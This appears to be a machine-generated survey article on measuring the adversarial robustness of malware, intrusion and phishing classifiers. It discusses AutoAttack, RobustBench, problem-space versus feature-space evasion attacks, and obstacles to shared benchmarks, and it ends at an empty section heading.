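# Measuring the adversarial robustness of security classifiers without a standard attack suite

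## Security classifiers, evasion attacks and standard attack suites

A security classifier is a model that labels a file, network flow, web page or message as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, intrusion detection systems and phishing filters contain such models, usually alongside hand-written rules. Unlike most other uses of machine learning, security classification involves people who gain from wrong labels and change their malicious samples to cause them. Spammers, for instance, garble the words that filters look for, or pad a message with words typical of legitimate mail. A classifier's adversarial robustness is the extent to which its labels stay correct under such changes.

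Researchers measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed. Since 2020, image classification researchers have shared an attack suite, a fixed set of attack implementations and settings that they run against many models. Most security domains have no such suite, so research groups write their own attacks, and their success rates are hard to compare.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

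A detector first turns a sample into a list of numbers called features. These might be counts of certain words in an email or the system functions a program calls. The possible lists make up the feature space, and the emails and programs themselves make up the problem space. The model computes a score from the features and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) writes the score as g(x) and sets the threshold at zero, so a sample x counts as legitimate if g(x) is below zero and as malicious otherwise.

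The choice of threshold affects both the true positive rate, which is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of benign samples that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold raises both. Even a small false positive rate matters in practice, because benign samples usually far outnumber malicious ones. A mail filter that handles a million legitimate messages a day with a false positive rate of 0.1% holds back a thousand of them. Operators therefore tend to decide first how many false alarms they can tolerate and then see what true positive rate that allows. The threshold also affects robustness. A detector that flags everything is impossible to evade but useless, so an evasion result means little unless the threshold is known.

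### Evasion attacks and what the attacker can see

An evasion attack alters a malicious input at test time so that the classifier labels it benign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A proper description of an attack must include its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

On what the attacker wants, Biggio and colleagues make a point that is easy to miss. It would seem enough to push a sample just across the threshold, but the defender could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly. A more serious attacker looks for the sample with the lowest score within reach:

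minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious sample, d measures the distance between it and the altered version, and d_max is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attack allows. For spam, d might count altered words. In their tests on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only add content, because they consider removing it infeasible.

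Biggio and colleagues search for the minimum by gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change in the features that lowers the score fastest. The search may reach a part of the feature space where the classifier saw hardly any training samples and its score therefore means little. To counter this, they add a term that pulls the altered sample towards known benign ones, but the attack then needs more modifications. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, separates optimisation-based attacks like this one from heuristic attacks, in which the attacker skips the formal search and makes changes that seem likely to work, such as copying the structure of benign files.

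The attacker's access to the classifier determines which searches are possible. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model and compute gradients directly. With score-based black-box access, the attacker can only submit samples and read the scores, but can still tell whether a change helped when the verdict stays the same. With label-only black-box access, the attacker sees only the verdict and can't distinguish a change that brings the sample halfway to the threshold from one that does nothing. Attackers with little access can also try a transfer attack, in which they gather similar data, train a substitute classifier (on the target's own verdicts, if they can query it), attack the substitute, and try the result on the real target.

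### AutoAttack

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. Most of the prominent papers were about images. Typically a team tested its defence with an attack it had configured itself and reported high robustness, and another team later broke the defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced much of this problem to poorly tuned attacks.

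The usual test was projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack. It repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Its success depends heavily on the step size, which researchers set by hand. It also depends on the formula for the error. The standard formula, cross-entropy, has almost no gradient when the classifier is extremely confident, and a model can reach that confidence just by multiplying all its output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein found a published model where this had happened. The gradient was zero for nearly every pixel, and PGD failed until they divided the outputs by a constant.

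AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress slows. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. If any of the four attacks succeeds on an image, AutoAttack counts the classifier as not robust on that image.

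The variety of attacks matters. Against one defence from 2020, the cross-entropy version of PGD left the classifier 89.48% accurate, while the other version reduced its accuracy to zero. A team that used only the first attack would have reported that the defence was robust. Against another model, FAB had no effect and Square Attack was the most effective of the four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with deterministic outputs and compared the results with the robust accuracy reported in the original papers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of the models. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty points for eight, and the robust accuracy of one model for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 of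 a point, and the original evaluation had used an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

Even when researchers use the same attack, they can choose different images, limits and models for comparison. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark built around AutoAttack that standardises these choices too. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Attacks may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The benchmark relies on limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Other rankings cover CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, and one CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall size of the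 change instead of its size at each pixel.

The maintainers evaluate submitted models themselves and publish the ranking. They accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that violate these conditions often defeat gradient-based attacks without becoming much more robust, and testing them fairly requires an attack designed for each one. Croce and colleagues concede that the exclusions may bias the ranking, but they preferred reliable figures for some defences to doubtful figures for all. The RobustBench website's repository still listed the three conditions in late 2025.

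The maintainers do not treat AutoAttack's figure as final, even for admissible models. They invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test and so conflict with the idea of a fixed suite. A separate column in the ranking gives the best known robust accuracy, which takes all these results into account. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, so this pattern suggests that something is blocking the gradients.

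### Why a tested attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy, properly defined, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. No attack tries every permitted change. When an attack succeeds, it proves that the classifier fails on that input; when it does not, a stronger attack might still succeed. So

true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under the tested attacks

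and each further attack can only lower the right-hand side or leave it alone. Exact computation is intractable in general, even for very small networks. Methods that prove robustness mathematically supply a lower bound, but often one far below the truth. For a detector the same logic runs the other way round: if an attack evades it on 30% of malicious samples, then a perfect attacker with the same permitted changes would evade it on at least 30% of those samples, and possibly on all of them.

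One of the models that Croce and Hein tested shows how loose the bound can be. The model's own paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then got 7.4% on the same network by running Square Attack with 30 random restarts, where AutoAttack uses one.

In April 2026 RobustBench ranked a model called MeanSparse second, although it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest of any entry. An adaptive attack, which replaces the part of the network that obstructs gradients with a smooth approximation, had reduced its score to 73.10%, just below the leader's 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, ranked the same models by their AutoAttack scores and so named MeanSparse the most robust. Which model ranks first therefore depends on whether the ranking counts only the standard attacks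 or all known ones.

### Is the standard attack realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack's default changes to images are unrealistically strong and so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice. They trained an undefended image classifier, attacked it with AutoAttack and five older methods, and trained a simple detector to recognise altered images from their frequency patterns. They scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed.

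On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image, but a version of the detector that used only the images themselves caught all the altered ones. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that search for very small changes, fooled the classifier just as reliably, but the same detector missed 53% and 43% of their images, respectively. AutoAttack was easier to detect on larger images. On ImageNet, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 pixels a side and 4% at 64. Lorenz and colleagues judged that AutoAttack remained too easy to detect even with a lower perturbation limit.

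The experiment shows that success against a bare classifier can overstate what an attack would achieve against a whole system, but it is less convincing as a measure of realism. The combined score leaves out false alarms. For the detector that caught every AutoAttack image, the accuracy figures imply that about 7% of the images it flagged were clean, in a test where altered images were plentiful. Altered images are rare in ordinary use, so false alarms would make up a far larger share of the flagged images. AutoAttack was also built to fool a single classifier, and nobody had adapted it to evade the detector. The choice of an undefended classifier matters as well, because attacks at 8/255 leave such models with almost no accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 326 image models, likewise found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all the undefended ones below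 0.1 accuracy, where the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. RobustBench mostly ranks models trained to resist attack, and their scores are more spread out.

If Lorenz and colleagues are right that no real attacker would make changes like AutoAttack's, the standard would be a poor predictor of what happens in deployment. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety there. The standard would still expose defences that only appeared to work, because a strong attack can do that without being plausible. It would also still allow comparisons under equal conditions. A model that withstands every change up to 8/255 also withstands all smaller ones, although two models may rank differently under a small limit than under a large one.

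### What the suite holds constant

In practice, researchers have kept the standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark. The benchmark's ranking has become dated, however. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 models in the main track, all published between 2018 and 2024. The list below gives the conditions these models share.

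| Held constant | Setting in the main ranking |
|---|---|
| Test data | The CIFAR-10 test images |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label |
| Attacker's access | Full view of the model, though one of the four attacks uses only scores |
| Permitted changes | Up to 8/255 for each colour value |
| Search among those changes | Four attacks with public code and fixed numbers of steps and queries |
| Scoring | An image is lost if any attack succeeds; accuracy on unaltered images appears alongside |
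| Admissible models | Usable gradients, no randomness, no optimisation during classification |
| Evaluator | The maintainers, using the submitted model |
| Corrections | Outside attacks can lower the best known figure |

Small departures from these settings affect the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard. That difference is close to the 0.61-point gap between first and second place.

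*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that the models ranked by the suite differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data, so a higher rank does not show that a training method is better. The leading model, for example, was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Comparing training methods requires controlling for these differences.

Croce and colleagues named malware detection among the fields to which their benchmark might extend, and asked for help from people with the necessary expertise. Some rows of the table would need only modest changes. For instance, the attacker's goal narrows to one kind of error, having malware classified as benign. The permitted changes are harder to adapt because a program, unlike a picture, must still run after it is altered.

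## Why attacks on images do not carry over to files, traffic and web pages

Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates a new value for each pixel, and those values are the altered image. The same calculation on a malware detector's features yields a list of feature values. Someone must then build a working program that has those values, and often no such program exists. Network traffic and web pages present the same problem.

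### Two spaces and the mapping between them

Much of the later literature uses the definitions in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's notation, a feature mapping φ turns each object z in the problem space Z into a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space X, and the classifier computes its score g from x alone.

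DREBIN, an Android malware detector that researchers often attack, uses a simple mapping from apps to vectors. Each entry in the vector is 1 if the app contains a particular item, such as a permission, a web address or a call to a specific system function (an API call), and 0 if it does not. The detector multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results.

A feature-space attack changes the vector directly:

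minimise g(x + δ), subject to δ obeying Ω

Here δ is the change and Ω is a set of rules for it, for example that entries may go from 0 to 1 but not back. A problem-space attack changes the object:

minimise g(φ(T(z))), subject to T(z) obeying Γ

T is a sequence of edits, and Γ is the set of conditions that make the result usable.

For images, the difference between feature-space and problem-space attacks hardly matters, because an attacker can set every pixel independently and any array of values between 0 and 255 is an image. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if the attacker's available edits can produce every permitted change to the features, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a successful problem-space attack.

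### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Outside such domains, an attacker who has found a promising vector x + δ still needs an object that maps to it. Feature extraction discards information, so many different apps share one vector. Other vectors belong to no app. The attacker also can't pass gradients back through the mapping to the object, as they could through the inner layers of an image network, because a program that searches a file for strings has no gradient. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evasion attacks on malware detectors, still attributes the problem to this loss of information. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that read sequences of API calls, notes that some points in the feature space match no valid, executable program.

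It is easy to construct feature vectors that no real input could produce. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives the example of adding 0.05 to the feature for a call to CreateFile, which is impossible because a program either contains the call or doesn't. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes traffic data whose features include the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. The number of bytes must equal the product of the other two, so an attack that raises only the number of bytes produces a vector that no real traffic could have. A phishing detector might similarly count the links on a page and compute the share that lead to other sites. On a page with ten links, that share can be 0.3 or 0.4 but not 0.37.

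The machines exchanging the traffic also rely on some of its features. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) notes that random changes to port numbers or to TCP flags, the markers that open and close a connection, may interrupt the communication or break the protocol's rules.

Researchers have two ways around the problem. They can use an approximate inverse, which translates a change in the features into edits that should roughly produce it, as *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) does. Or they can edit the object, extract its features again and check how the score changed.

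### Four conditions for a problem-space attack

Pierazzi and colleagues divide Γ into four kinds of condition and ask the designers of an attack to state all of them.

The available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attack might add code but not remove any, because removing code could disable the malware.

Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define the condition by a set of automated tests. An attack that passes these tests may still change behaviour that they don't check.

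Plausibility means that the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically and may require human judges. A phishing page must convince its victims as well as any analyst.

Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive any cleaning the defender does without machine learning, such as stripping out code that never runs. One earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could detect and remove the unused permissions. Simple checks would also find the traces that a second attack left in the apps it altered.

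Some of these conditions have no counterpart in Ω. For example, if file size is not a feature, no rule about feature vectors can require an altered app to be about as large as a normal one. Γ is therefore usually stricter than Ω, and a vector that obeys every rule in Ω may still not match any app the attacker can build.

### Side-effect features

Even when an attacker can make the intended change, it rarely comes alone. Adding an API call to a program means supplying valid arguments and importing the code that the call depends on, and the detector may see those too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features and write them as η:

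φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The attacker chose δ to lower the score, but η depends on the program's requirements and may raise or lower it. The same inserted code can have different side effects in different programs. If the feature-space attack only just crossed the threshold, the finished program may land on either side of it. Attackers therefore have another reason to aim for the lowest score they can reach, as Biggio and colleagues recommended.

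Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, work through an example with three features and a linear detector, one that adds up weighted features as DREBIN does. The app has the vector (0, 1, 0), and the attacker may make one of two edits. Feature 2 weighs heavily towards a malicious verdict, so an attacker who looks only at the weights would hide it. In this app, however, the edit that hides feature 2 also introduces feature 3. The vector becomes (0, 0, 1), and the score changes by

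−w₂ + w₃ = 0

because the two features have equal weights. The other edit lowers the score by 0.5, which is less than hiding feature 2 seemed to promise but more than it delivers.

To find the better edit automatically, Scano and colleagues record the effects of all edits in a matrix E, with a row for each feature and a column for each edit. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it leaves it alone. Multiplying the detector's weights by this matrix gives the effect of each complete edit on the score, side effects included:

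wᵀE = (−0.5, 0)

Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to calculate side effects in advance for objects such as programs. Scano and colleagues show how to do so for DREBIN, by matching the strings that an edit adds or hides against the feature list. Their small edits make this easier. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack instead transplants whole pieces of code from benign apps, along with the dependencies of each piece. When Scano and colleagues reran that attack against DREBIN, after repairing faults in its code, the predicted number of changed features averaged 5.0 per app, but the actual number averaged 20.7. Against SecSVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, the predicted average was 13.3 and the actual average was 26.6.

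### Three image attacks on a malware detector

Rashid and Such tested three well-known black-box image attacks on a malware detector without adapting them. The tests appear in an appendix to their paper on MalProtect, a defence that watches for suspicious sequences of queries, but the detector in these tests did not use that defence. The Boundary attack starts from a sample that the target already labels as the attacker wants, and moves it step by step towards the original. HopSkipJump works in much the same way but estimates a gradient to choose its steps. ZOO estimates gradients from how the target's scores respond to tiny changes in the input.

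Rashid and Such attacked a neural network that they had trained on adversarial examples. They tested it on two collections of Android apps and one collection of Windows programs, with each app or program represented as a vector of zeros and ones. After an attack altered a vector, they rounded each entry to 0 or 1 and reversed every change that their rules forbade. On Android, for instance, an attack could add a requested permission but not remove one, and on Windows it could only add features.

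None of the three attacks evaded the network even once. Rashid and Such's own black-box attack, which copies randomly chosen features from benign samples, evaded it more than 80% of the time.

The zero comes from how the attacks search. They look for small adjustments to continuous values, and rounding erases any that do not move an entry past 0.5. Larger changes often broke a rule, and the reversal then undid them. The search used no information about either step. Rashid and Such's attack, by contrast, applies the rules before each query, so the detector only classifies vectors that the attacker is allowed to use.

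The zero is therefore almost useless as a measurement of the detector. An attack that never succeeds shows only that robust accuracy is at most 100%, which was already known, while the other attack shows that it is below 20%. Rashid and Such conclude only that the three attacks do not suit malware. But researchers who tested a defence with HopSkipJump alone could report the same zero as evidence of robustness.

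The 80% figure has its own weakness, because Rashid and Such never built the altered programs. They describe their rules as a lower bound on preserved functionality and cite earlier work in which more than 60% of the samples made under similar rules ran as expected in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Some of their successful vectors may therefore not correspond to any working malware.

### Network records that describe no traffic

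Intrusion detection researchers more often make the opposite error of counting evasions that no attacker could carry out. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks, including PGD and ZOO, on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an established dataset of network connections. They then filtered out records that broke basic rules. A record must have exactly one protocol, for example, and a TCP connection can't use a service that runs only over UDP.

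The filter for invalid records rejected up to 80.3% of an attack's examples. PGD and two related attacks did poorly because they tend to change every feature at once, whereas an attack that alters only a few features was more practical. Removing the invalid records reduced the attacks' severity, the study's measure of how much they harm the classifier, by 52.49% to 99.84% in most cases.

The exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. The published filter covers only TCP and checks categories and binary values, but not relations between quantities such as duration, packets and bytes, so some of the records it accepts may still be impossible. The attacks also searched without applying the rules, as in the MalProtect test. Four of them produced no example against a convolutional network that passed the filter, and Grini and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex models are more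 robust. But an attack that applied the rules from the start might have found valid examples against that network too.

Research from 2026 pays more attention to this problem but has not solved it. *NetDiffuser* (2026) identifies the constraints of network data and enforces them while generating its examples. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) criticises two earlier studies of universal perturbations (single changes meant to work on many different inputs) for ignoring protocol rules, valid ranges and the arithmetic links between features.

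*Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) clips its altered records so that, for instance, counts are not negative and the number of packets fits the byte volume, and calls this a projection onto the valid problem space. By Pierazzi and colleagues' definitions, though, the result is a feature vector that satisfies the feature-space constraints Ω. Clipping does not ensure that someone could send traffic with those features and still carry out the intrusion.

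In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) test intrusion detectors with an evasion attack that is allowed to change every feature and does not enforce protocol rules. They describe the weakness they find as "model-space vulnerability" and do not claim that each altered record could be real traffic.

### Feature-space attacks as a worst case

Such a finding may still be useful to a defender. If Ω permits all the feature vectors that real edits can produce, a feature-space attacker can do everything a real attacker can, and more. A detector that withstands the feature-space attacker must then also withstand the real one. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. Feature-space attacks are also faster to run. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds to generate a malware example with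 PGD and 45.3 seconds with AIMED, which edits real Windows programs.

In terms of true robust accuracy, the argument says that

feature-space robust accuracy ≤ problem-space robust accuracy

An experiment, however, gives only an upper bound on the feature-space value, and that bound may be above or below the problem-space value. A failed feature-space attack therefore guarantees nothing about real programs unless there is a proof that no better feature-space attack exists.

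Such a proof is possible for some detectors. A detector is monotonic if its score never falls when features are added. If attackers can only add features, a monotonic detector that flags a piece of malware will also flag every altered version, so there is no need to work out which versions would run. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on this property and proves that every robust detector can be broken down into a mapping to some feature space and a monotonic detector on that space. The assumption that attackers can only add features is partly realistic, because removing certain features requires the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. The argument does not hold for attackers who have the source code, since they can remove those features.

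The worst-case argument also fails if Ω is too narrow. Researchers used to images often cap the number or size of feature changes, but a malware author can add extra code with little effort. In Scano and colleagues' tests, the transplantation attack altered 913.5 components per app on average. A proof that a detector withstands 50 changed features does not cover such an attack.

When Ω is broad, readers may mistake a feature-space success rate for an estimate of the real risk. *Phantomware* (2026) states formally that a detector may recognise every working variant of a given piece of malware. No attack algorithm can then succeed on that sample, however long it runs. A feature-space attack might still appear to succeed by using a vector that does not correspond to any program. Comparisons between detectors also become less reliable, since one detector may do worse than another only on vectors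 that no attacker can reach.

The gap between the worst case and a real attack depends on the detector and the edits available. For DREBIN and SecSVM, it seems small. Scano and colleagues used a feature-space attack without side effects as their worst case. Both this attack and their own problem-space attack evaded the two detectors every time, and the problem-space attack could do so by changing the same number of features. If they had compared the worst case only with transplantation, it would have looked much more pessimistic than it was.

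Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a detector on unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate protects it against realistic attacks. It did for detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. FENCE, an attack that adjusts linked features together, produced only examples that satisfied the known rules for the traffic data, while none of the PGD examples did. Yet after training on PGD examples, the detectors withstood FENCE on every sample in all three datasets. Before that training, one detector had failed on every sample.

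This success is more limited than it sounds. FENCE was the only realistic attack in the botnet test, and it is a feature-space attack, although its designers say its vectors can be turned back into traffic. One of the three detectors was also poor to begin with. Its ROC AUC, which measures how well scores separate malicious from benign samples, was 63.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

Training on unrealistic examples helped less in text classification. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a detector of offensive tweets on sentences with swapped characters, then attacked it by replacing words with synonyms. Its robust accuracy rose from 11.56% to 19.2%, compared with 43.21% after training on synonym replacements. For Windows malware, training on PGD examples gave little or no protection against the AIMED attack.

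Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to where the examples lie in the feature space. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved samples in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. On malware, the unrealistic examples moved in different directions from AIMED's and stayed much closer to the originals. A researcher therefore has to run the realistic attack on at least some samples to learn whether the less demanding one is an adequate substitute.

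## Why shared attack benchmarks have been slow to appear

Malware researchers have known for years that they lack a common way to test attacks. Soon after AutoAttack appeared, Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, reviewed eleven attacks that produce executable malware rather than just feature vectors. Three targeted MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and two targeted DREBIN. Most of the others targeted custom models or commercial antivirus products. The reported evasion rates were all high, but Park and Yener could not compare them fairly because the datasets, detectors and threat models differed. Some attacks, for example, assumed access to the malware's source code. Park and Yener wanted more consistency but doubted that such a young field would agree on a baseline detector, so they advised researchers to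 test each attack on several detectors.

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, called for a standard testbed and for measures beyond evasion, such as how well an altered file preserves its function. In another survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) called for a platform with shared datasets, target detectors, attacks, defences and metrics, and noted that researchers working on images, text and graphs already had public toolkits. In *EXE-Bench*, a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) still object that earlier studies differed in their data, detection thresholds and attack settings.

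### No common unit for a small change

The perturbation budget of an image attack can be a single number because every pixel value has the same range and meaning. Features in security data have different units. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) note in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a network record combines numerical, categorical and textual features, and that even two numerical features can have very different ranges. Adding one to a packet count hardly changes the record, whereas adding one to the protocol number changes it to that of a different protocol, or possibly of none. Other features, such as the number of bytes the target sends back, depend on the target's behaviour, so the attacker can't set them directly.

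Counting edits instead of features does not help much, because a small change and a much larger one could each count as one edit. Scano and colleagues give the example of adding one web address to an Android app. Their own attack puts the address in a small new method. Transplantation takes the entire class containing the address from a benign app and adds it along with stand-ins for other classes it refers to.

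A benchmark could still adopt a measure by convention. Ponte and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of bytes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one file into another. This allows attacks that overwrite part of a file to be compared with attacks that add material to it. However, the distance is a poor guide to how difficult a change is for the attacker. Appending a megabyte of unused data to a program gives a distance of about a million and usually leaves the program working, while changing one byte of its code gives a distance of one and may break it. The measure also applies only to files, so intrusion and phishing researchers would need their own.

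Limiting the size of a change may matter less for malware than for images. RobustBench keeps changes small so that the correct label stays the same. With malware, researchers can test whether the altered program is still malicious, however large it has become. A suite could therefore specify the permitted edits and the test, and report the size of the change as a separate result. Without a common unit for that size, malware researchers could not simply copy the image benchmark's settings, but they could have chosen others.

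### Restricted data

Researchers can all download the same CIFAR-10 images, but malware is harder to obtain because, as Ling and colleagues explain, security companies usually treat the raw files as private property. Two studies may also label the same file differently. Researchers often take labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus engines, and the engines often give different results. Some researchers use the result from one trusted engine, and others take a vote.

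EMBER, a well-known dataset of Windows programs, does not include the programs themselves. Ponte and colleagues needed them because their attacks edit files and many of their detectors read raw bytes, so they had to retrieve them through VirusTotal. They recovered 349,994 of the 400,000 benign programs, or 87%, and all but eight of the 400,000 malicious ones, which they report as 99%.

The gap in the benign data barely affects the supply of malware to attack, but it changes the data researchers use to train detectors and set thresholds. A group that repeats the retrieval later may also get a different set of files.

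Recovery on this scale suggests that restrictions mostly make data harder to obtain, not unobtainable. A benchmark can provide file identifiers and leave each group to fetch the files, but this excludes groups without the necessary access. Some material is openly available. Ling and colleagues mention a few public collections of Windows malware, and Android researchers can download apps from the AndroZoo repository. In intrusion detection, data quality seems to be a bigger problem than access. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an earlier survey's criticism that some of the datasets are outdated and most resemble one another.

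### Missing attack code

A suite also needs attacks that other people can run. Scano and colleagues checked ten earlier problem-space attacks on Android malware detectors and found public attack code for five: Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack, EvadeDroid, AdvDroidZero, HRAT and ADE. They found none for Yang and colleagues' attack, Android HIV, BagAmmo, GenDroid or EAGLE. Three of the four attacks from 2023 are among those without code, so age does not explain the difference.

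| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | 5 | 5 |
| Code for testing whether altered apps still work | 0 | 10 |

The problem in the second row of the table is more serious for a benchmark. Even with the attack code, another group can't repeat the original check that the altered apps still worked. It has to write its own test, and a stricter or looser test gives a different success rate for the same attack. Scano and colleagues add that bugs and sparse documentation often make the published attack code hard to use.

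Missing source code is also common outside Android research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 88 adversarial machine learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that only half had public source code. Their sample covered the wider field, not only security classifiers.

Five public attacks would still have been enough to start a suite, since AutoAttack contains only four. Someone would have had to repair them, give them a common interface and write a shared functionality test. This work takes a long time and produces no new attack to publish, which may be part of the reason nobody did it sooner. The lack of a suite may also partly explain the missing code, since an attack's designers have more reason to publish usable code when a benchmark could include it.

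### Commercial tools and fear of misuse

Some research on attacks depends on commercial products. Ling and colleagues describe one attack whose designers used IDA Pro, a commercial program for analysing compiled code, to compare malware before and after alteration. Other attacks target commercial antivirus software, which is hard to include in a benchmark because the vendor controls access and may update the software between tests. Apruzzese and colleagues note that it is hard to find a real detection system that is open to researchers.

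Licence fees alone probably explain little of the delay. Ponte and colleagues list Radare2 and Ghidra as free alternatives to IDA Pro, and avoided all three by choosing features that a program can read directly from the file. Hardware was a greater inconvenience than licence fees in Scano and colleagues' functionality test. They ran the apps on a physical phone because much modern malware detects emulators (software imitations of a phone) and some of the apps could not be installed on an emulator.

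Fear of helping criminals is another plausible reason to withhold attack code, but there is little evidence that researchers have withheld it for that reason. Scano and colleagues do not mention misuse when they criticise the lack of open code. Apruzzese and colleagues argue for disclosure on other grounds, recommending a "just culture" in which researchers expect mistakes in published code and learn from them. This addresses fear of embarrassment more than fear of misuse. Without a statement from the people who kept their code private, it is a guess that misuse worried them.

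If publishing attacks is a concern, it need not rule out a benchmark. RobustBench's maintainers already evaluate submitted models themselves, and the maintainers of a malware benchmark could do the same while keeping their attacks private. Outsiders could not then check the attacks for errors.

### Drift

Malware and legitimate software change more from year to year than the subjects of image benchmarks, such as horses, so a fixed test set of programs becomes less representative over time. Park and Yener warn that old malware may not reflect current behaviour, particularly when criminals move to new platforms. They also worry that benign samples, which researchers often collect from a fresh installation of an operating system, may not resemble the programs that people download.

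Knowing each sample's age would help, but even that can be hard to find out. Ponte and colleagues wanted to test detectors on programs from successive periods, using a dataset called Speakeasy, and looked for the programs on VirusTotal. Only 33% were there, and only 7% of those, about 2% of the total, had a date when the file was first seen. Every file on the service had a date of first submission, but 45% of these dates fell after the dataset was collected, so they could not be right. Ponte and colleagues instead used the timestamps inside the programs, which malware authors can forge, and discarded the implausible ones.

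Detectors also change. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments on intrusion detection, regular retraining on recent data could weaken gradient-based attacks even when the new data contained no adversarial examples. A robustness score for one version of a detector may therefore not hold for the version in use a few months later.

Researchers can still compare detectors on the same old malware, though drift makes it less certain that the better one would also do better today. Ponte and colleagues, for example, ranked 30 detectors by attacking programs from 2017 or earlier. A benchmark could also add a dated batch of samples each year, but its maintainers would then have to rerun the older detectors on every new batch to keep the ranking consistent, which CIFAR-10 has never required.

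### Do real attackers compute gradients?

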